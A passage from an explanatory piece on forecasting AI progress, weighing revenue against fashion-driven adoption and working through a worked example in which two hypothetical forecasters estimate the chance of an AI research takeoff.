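Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI's abilities will improve slowly, but they are weak evidence about productivity, because benchmarks measure how well models do on tests and revenue measures what customers pay. Most forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and sales, but they correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared.

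If AI companies' revenue beats forecasts, that is some evidence that AI is useful, because firms that spend heavily have a reason to check what they get. But revenue would also beat forecasts if a fashion were stronger than forecasters expected. Seeing whether firms renew after a steep price rise would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two forecasters who agree about fashion

Suppose that two forecasters, Ines and Tomas, both think that only fashion sustains 60% of company adoption. They want to estimate the chance that AI research takes off within five years, which they calculate as

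chance of takeoff = chance that funding lasts × chance that research takes off if it does

Ines and Tomas make different forecasts of AI takeoff, and neither view conflicts with the evidence. Ines thinks a few heavy users provide most of the revenue and know what they are getting, so she puts the chance that funding lasts at 80%. She also thinks most AI research consists of experiments that AI can run, and puts the chance that research takes off if funding lasts at 50%. Multiplying the two gives her a forecast of 40%. Tomas expects investors to panic when light users cancel, and thinks choosing the right experiments will keep research slow. He puts the same two chances at 50% and 20%, so his forecast is 10%.

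If a better survey found that fashion sustained only 30% of adoption, Ines might raise her estimate for funding to 85% and Tomas his to 60%. Their forecasts would rise only slightly, to about 43% and 12%. If METR instead found in late 2027 that research at several laboratories was still accelerating because of AI, they might raise their estimates for research to 70% and 40%. Their forecasts would then be 56% and 20%, even though their beliefs about company adoption had not changed.
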